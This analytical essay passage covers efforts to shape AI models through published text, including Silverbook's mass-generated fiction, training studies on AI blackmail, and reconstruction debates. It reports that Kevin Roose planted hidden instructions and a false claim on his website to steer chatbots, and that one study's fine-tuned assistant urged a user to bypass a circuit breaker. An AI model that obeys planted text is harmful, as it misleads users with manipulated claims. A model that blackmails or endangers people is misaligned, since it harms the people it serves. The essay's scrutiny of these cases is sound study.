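One way to have more influence is to publish far more text. Alexander calls this the Silverbook strategy, after Aaron Silverbook, who wanted to make models kinder by generating thousands of novels about helpful AIs. Silverbook, in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, guessed that training data contained about a billion words of science fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaved in 70% of it. He could generate a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so he thought about $7,000 would double the amount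 of fiction about good AIs. His example of the stories he was worried about was "Clippy", by Gwern. (Gwern later joined in. The *‘fiction by AI’ tag* on his site lists a 2026 "Hyperstition AI Unslop Contest" under both their names.)

Silverbook was modest about the plan, writing that any strategy that depends on the internet being nice is "already doomed". Alexander gave him a $5,000 grant. In the announcement, which the blog post *Here's an Idea for You* (2025) reproduces, Alexander recalls ending a sceptical essay with what he thought was a joke, suggesting that someone could simply write a few thousand books about AI behaving well.

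Aaron Silverbook, who wrote *Silicon Morality Plays*, later released 5,000 novels, most of them based on existing plots. In one, Huckleberry Finn has an AI companion who doesn't turn evil in the third act. He supplied the plots because models tended to start storylines and lose track of them.

Tice and colleagues added 5,219 such stories, about 880 million tokens, to midtraining. The stories reduced bad choices much less than short documents about high-stakes decisions did. The researchers suggest that most of the text in a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, and that a small model may not generalise from good behaviour in an adventure story to a decision about deceiving its developers.

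Silverbook next generated 40,000 short stories about angelic beings who are always helpful to humanity. The idea was to train a model on the stories and then tell it that it was one of these beings. *Special Persona Training* reports mildly positive results, but dense, repetitive statements that the beings were always good seemed to work better. Silverbook wrote that he had become a bit more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to give an AI a character.

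Fiction did better at Anthropic, where adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents cut blackmail and similar behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories narrated the characters' reasoning and emotions, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. *Story Imprinting* (2026) may help explain the difference. In its experiments, an assistant fine-tuned on very short stories took on traits of human characters who resembled it. After training on stories in which helpers became harmful when insulted, the assistant told a rude user to bypass a circuit breaker. A story about a patient human adviser might therefore influence an assistant more than one about a robot on a raft.

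None of these tests shows that flooding the internet works, because the researchers didn't rely on a crawler to collect the stories. Novels totaling 880 million tokens would make up about 0.006% of 15 trillion tokens of English web text. If flooding did work, anyone with money could do it, including the governments whose scripted news is already in training data.

### Ground rules and tastes

Alexander isn't sure he would want his writing to move an AI toward his values, even if it could. He describes a liberal bargain in which people agree on some ground rules, such as freedom, fairness and positive-sum trade, and then build whatever lives they like on top, which he calls the superstructure. An AI that consults people about their values must already have something like the right ground rules, so it hardly needs his. His tastes belong to the superstructure, which by definition nobody should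 impose on anyone else.

He looks for a way around this. An AI might have just enough ground rules to know to consult people, then put the open questions to an electorate of all humans, living and dead. One might be whether to accept the repugnant conclusion, the claim in population ethics that a vast number of lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller number of very happy ones. But he doubts there are enough such questions to justify a whole writing career when a short list of moral opinions would do. The same doubt applies to Gwern's comparison with voting.

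Alexander also wonders how far he would want his "dead hand" to reach. He asks whether he should vote no if everyone in the year 3000 wanted to abolish love, and whether he could stop his descendants from writing bad poetry. One reader pointed out that people once accepted slavery, blood feuds and infanticide as part of human life. A writer of that time could have passed those values on in good faith.

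Keeping quiet doesn't solve this problem, because a model still learns from everyone else. How people write may matter more than whether they do. If an essay gives its reasons, later readers, human or AI, can reject them, while thousands of novels written to shift an average offer no argument to reject. But the worry is most serious for personal tastes, which are also the values that writing is best placed to preserve. A capable AI might work out fair ground rules by itself, but it can learn tastes only from the people who have them.

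Alexander once spent half an hour trying to talk someone out of training AIs on hundreds of great works of literature and ethics. The man had good connections at major AI companies and said he would do it anyway. He invited Alexander to recommend a book, but Alexander couldn't think of one.

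## Leaving a record of oneself

Tyler Cowen has never wanted to write an autobiography. He told Perell that it would feel too narcissistic and probably wouldn't sell many copies. But he has written 16 or 17 books, recorded hundreds of podcasts and blogged every day for about 22 years, so he thinks models already have most of what they would need to write his biography for anyone who asks. He planned about twenty posts to fill the gaps. His years in Fall River might take two, covering the name of the family dog, what he thought of the neighbours and why so many Syrians lived nearby. He called this filler and didn't find it very interesting. Marginal Revolution's *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025) quotes Rothman, a New Yorker writer, on the posts Cowen began publishing about "mostly unremarkable periods of his life".

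Cowen doesn't know how many people will want this biography, but making it possible takes him so little effort that he sees no reason not to. He calls the result a kind of intellectual immortality and says he has almost achieved it already. He isn't sure how much he values it, and says he is "not hung up on it".

In the same interview, Cowen named biography as a kind of book that AI can't really write, because it can't interview the subject's high school teacher. A model that relied on his posts would have the same problem, and would produce something closer to the autobiography he didn't want to write, because he would have chosen most of the facts.

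In his Bloomberg column, Cowen makes a larger promise to everyone else. He writes that even famous thinkers are eventually forgotten, but "not by the AIs", and that people will be able to find out what their great-grandparents thought about a topic. He advises writing about many subjects, including what upsets you and what you treasure, and recording podcasts to preserve your voice and how you react to others. This may work for Cowen, but models learn very little about people who appear in few documents. A family that wants to consult a great-grandmother's opinions would do better to keep her writing and give it to whatever model is current.

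### What text keeps and what it loses

Patel asked Gwern which facts about the present would be completely inaccessible to historians in a transhuman future. Gwern answered that a person's stable traits, the ones that would survive a blow to the head and amnesia, will be "definitely recoverable" from their writing, unless they were pathologically private. He said that whatever a person could ordinarily forget, such as the events of their life, how they felt at a particular time or what they thought of a movie, will be lost if nobody writes it down.

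The claim about stable traits is a guess, and Gwern offers no test of it. The claim about memories is much more likely to be right, and more useful to a writer. It implies that the name of Cowen's dog may help a future biographer more than another post on a subject he has covered for twenty years, because a model could probably guess the post's contents.

Gwern uses a related rule to choose his own work. He tries to take on a project only if he would enjoy it whatever AI can do, it records something nobody has written down, or he can do just the human part, such as describing what he wants and why, and leave the rest to a later system. If AI progresses more slowly than he expects, he can go back and finish a project himself. He thinks many of the projects people work on now meet none of these conditions and will be useful for two or three years at best.

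The two test questions in his LessWrong comment are a shorter version of this rule. The second is whether you would still write something if an LLM could write it in four years. This mostly rules out chores, since someone who loves writing sonnets can answer yes even if a model will be able to write them.

Gwern asked these questions in August 2024, so more than half of the four years have passed. Models can already do much of what he had in mind. In *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*, he describes expanding a remark about the novel *Dune* into a short essay with a model's help, and says Claude Opus 4.6 can write a decent essay from a prompt with only two sentences of content. He thinks the bottleneck is increasingly having a good idea, and that those two sentences are more than most people or any current model would come up with.

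Gwern also told the bloggers at Inkhaven, a writing residency, to save the jokes, questions and rants that people usually laugh at and forget. A friend, Yuxi Liu, had written down the conversations at several Bay Area events. Gwern asked who would remember any of them if Liu hadn't.

### Two early cases

Gwern wants to do more than preserve himself. He told Patel that writers are also creating their future selves and can write for the persona they would like to become. In his LessWrong comment, he alludes to "beta uploading", a science fiction term for rebuilding a person from records of what they said and did, without scanning their brain. He prefers to call it "apotheosis".

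This aim conflicts with keeping an accurate record, because someone who writes as the person they wish they were describes a different person. Gwern may be aware of this, since the version of the comment on Gwern's site ends with a passage in which Jorge Luis Borges complains that the famous author who shares his name has a "perverse custom of falsifying and magnifying things".

Gwern gives two examples of writing that has already changed how models treat its author. The first is his own. He reports that current models often mention a mentor called "Gwern" when a conversation turns to what the model is. He says Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who studies how language models behave, traces this persona to his early writing about GPT-3, when he was one of the few people seriously asking what it is like to be a language model.

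This is plausible, because he wrote much of the text on a subject few others had covered. But Gwern's comment includes no transcripts or counts, and he introduces the claim with "apparently". The persona could also come from his thousands of forum comments or other people's discussions of him. To establish the cause, someone would have to train a model without his GPT-3 writing and see whether the mentor still appeared.

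The second example is Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times. In early 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, told him that it was in love with him and that he should leave his wife. His front-page story drew wide coverage, and Microsoft restricted the chatbot. Gwern told Patel that all current models mistreat Roose because the episode "revealed" him to be a liar who invades privacy, and that they know this whenever they interact with him. This is an overstatement, since a model usually has no information about who is typing unless someone provides it. The published evidence mainly covers what chatbots said when people asked about Roose.

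Roose gave his own account in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* on 30 August 2024, nine days after Gwern's comment. He theorized that models had trained on the coverage and learned to connect his name with the end of a prominent chatbot. Baldur Bjarnason, who writes about web development, had a simpler explanation, that many people online dislike Roose and models repeat what they say. Both explanations attribute the models' hostility to text about Roose, but they differ on whether Sydney had anything to do with it. One way to find out would be to ask the same models about columnists who attract as much abuse but have no connection to the end of a chatbot.

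Roose then tried to repair his reputation by adding invisible white text and coded instructions to his website, telling AI models to portray him favourably, according to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*. Harrison Dupré, in *Shady Firms Say They’re Already Manipulating Chatbots to Say Nice Things*, reports that researchers also fed a chatbot sequences of characters that were meaningless to people but designed to change its answers.

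Within days, chatbots were praising Roose and leaving out the old coverage unless someone asked for it. He said he couldn't rule out coincidence. If the text on his website caused the change, it almost certainly worked through retrieval, because a few days is far too short for a company to crawl a page, train a new model on it and release that model.

Roose also planted a false claim in the hidden text, that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT mentioned the prize but called it humorous and untrue. This is the most informative part of the experiment, because ChatGPT is very unlikely to have found the claim anywhere else. It shows that a chatbot answering questions about a person can use text from that person's website. The experiment doesn't explain why models had given negative answers about Roose, or establish that he changed what any model had learned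 in training.

Neither case began as an attempt to shape a future self, and other people wrote much of the text that hurt Roose. But a writer's own work can have the wrong effect too. The Decoder also describes the case of Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter. Microsoft's Copilot attributed crimes to him that he had reported on for years.

### Recognition comes before imitation

There is better evidence that models can recognise writers. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus tested GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual post-training, on two comments from the same discussion. Given only the text of each comment and a prompt for the author's name, the model assigned about a 92% probability to Gwern for his comment and about 6% to the AI researcher Beth Barnes for hers. Jacob Pfau replied that Gwern was a particularly easy case because he had posted more than 11,000 comments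 on LessWrong.

Gwern got the same result by pasting in his own new comments and asking the model to fill in the author. Because the comments were new, the model probably identified him by his style and interests rather than by recalling the text. But these were informal tests of very few writers, and the result for Barnes suggests that people who publish less are harder to identify, at least for a model from 2023.

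The gap may be closing. Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists a 2026 post by the blogger jefftk with the title "Automated Deanonymization Is Here".

Imitation seems to be lagging behind. Gwern's *'AI mode collapse' directory* includes a 2026 post by artifex0 on how close models like Anthropic's Fable come to copying Scott Alexander's style, and Gwern summarizes the answer as "Not Very". Cowen has had mixed reports about imitations of himself. Patel found that Claude played him well. Another man, who had asked OpenAI's o1 for advice before calling Cowen, told him that "the real Tyler" was better. Cowen asked whether he was also better than o1 pro, the more advanced version. Both men knew when they were talking to a model, so these are only impressions.

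It makes sense that models would learn to recognize a writer before they could imitate one well. A few habits may be enough to pick one writer out of a thousand, while a good imitation has to get nearly everything right, including which subjects the writer would choose to discuss. So people who write for the AIs may lose their anonymity years before any model can represent them well. Gwern similarly writes that "the threats are upfront and the payoff delayed".

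Gwern has more reason than most to worry about this. He told Patel that anonymity makes people read him before they dismiss him, and that it has kept them from mailing heroin to his home or sending armed police there. A model that attributes an unsigned comment to "Gwern" has linked it only to a pseudonym, but the memories he advises people to record are also the details most likely to identify them. Someone who writes under a pseudonym about a childhood street, a school and a dog may reveal their legal name and expose neighbours who never chose to be in training data.

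### An ape in a zoo

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says the idea of helping models recreate him gives him the creeps, though he has no practical objection to it. When he asks a model to write in his style, the result "captures all the quirks I hate most", and he suspects that every writer hates their own style. One reader thought this was true only of writers who want their prose to be transparent, and guessed that Joyce and Nabokov loved their own styles.

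A better imitation wouldn't change Alexander's mind. He puts up with his style because he has useful things to say. He thinks a superintelligence with something useful to say should keep the useful parts of his style and drop the rest. He doesn't want to be an ape in a "transhuman zoo", where visitors play with models of him to see what bloggers were like when everyone was stupid.

He also doubts that a reconstruction would be him. Many people have similar opinions and write in similar ways, so even a superintelligence might not be able to tell from his essays which of them to bring back. This is a serious problem for Gwern's "definitely recoverable" traits, since many people can share them. Memories are more distinctive, so someone who wanted to come back would have reason to write about Fall River. But a copy with all the right memories could still be a different person, and writing more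 wouldn't settle whether it was.

Not everyone who leaves a record needs to settle whether a reconstruction would be the same person. Cowen's biography and his advice to the great-grandchildren would be just as useful if he were never brought back. Dan Kagan-Kans, who describes Gwern's hopes in The American Scholar, says a reconstruction probably wouldn't have the same consciousness. He suggests that people who value what they bring to the world might still be glad for a close-enough version to offer it after they die.

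Alexander isn't sure he wants to be resurrectable at all, and asks "What about poor Miguel Acevedo?" Acevedo is a character in "Lena", a short story by qntm. He lets researchers scan his brain, and people keep copying the scan and putting the copies to work long after his death.

### The wager and its reverse

Kagan-Kans thinks the case for writing oneself down resembles Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even without certainty that God exists, because the possible loss from wasted piety is finite and the possible reward of salvation is infinite. In Kagan-Kans's version, people who write themselves down may get something close to infinite life if digital resurrection proves possible. If it doesn't, they have wasted some time, but they were going to die anyway and have at least written something that people alive now can enjoy.

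He admits that others will see resurrection by a machine as a curse or a betrayal of human dignity. For them he reverses the wager. If they want to be forgotten, which he calls "an honorable instinct and possibly a right", he says they must not write for AIs, or write at all.

The two wagers undermine each other. Suppose that writing more raises the chance of a good reconstruction by *g* and the chance of a bad one by *b*. If the good one is worth *G*, the bad one would cost *B*, and the writing itself costs *c*, then the expected gain is:

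*gG* − *bB* − *c*

If *G* is infinite and nothing can go wrong, it is always better to write. But if *B* is infinite too, the sum is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so the wager doesn't settle whether to write. If both are finite, the answer depends on *g* and *b*, and nobody has a good estimate of either. Kagan-Kans's worst case leaves out *B*, though Acevedo's fate is a fair example of it.

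His argument that resurrection is possible also has a gap. He says that if a human is basically a biological computer, a future machine should be able to emulate one, as a PC now emulates a Super Nintendo. But an emulator runs a copy of the game's code. A person's collected essays are more like recordings of someone playing the game, which many different programs could have produced.

The reverse wager is stricter than it needs to be. Someone who never writes will still appear in other people's text, as Roose did, and people who have already published can't reliably withdraw their work. Gwern's distinction allows a less drastic choice. If unwritten memories are unrecoverable, a person who wants to be forgotten could publish arguments and leave out their private life. A model might learn how they reasoned, but it would have much less material for rebuilding them.

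### More lasting than bronze

The literary critic Henry Oliver is glad that AI models might use his work. In his newsletter, The Common Reader, he points out that poets have always written for immortal fame, and that people still read Horace, who boasted of making a monument more lasting than bronze. Oliver thinks writing for the future now largely means writing for AI. He also likes Kagan-Kans's suggestion that a superintelligence might one day search every database and find the best forgotten writers.

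Horace's poems survived because people kept copying them. A model that has learned from a poem may be unable to reproduce it, and may offer only a summary or an imitation. That is a much poorer form of survival for a poet, whose exact words matter most, than for an economist who wants people to know his views.

Many of the replies to The Common Reader were hostile. Some readers said that language models only predict words and can't like or understand a book, so there is nobody there to write for. One called the idea "some kind of perverse ouroboros of capitalist futility". Another worried about a world where everyone reads the summary, and quoted the novelist Jun'ichirō Tanizaki's 1933 warning against distorting the arts to please machines.

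Two other complaints bear more directly on Oliver's hopes. One reader, who asks models for feedback on essays, said they always push the writing toward bullet points and business memos. Another said that models answer every request for an unconventional chapter of fiction with the same famous example, the PowerPoint chapter in Jennifer Egan's *A Visit From the Goon Squad*. A model that keeps citing Egan doesn't seem ready to discover an unknown novelist, though that reader conceded this might change in a few years.
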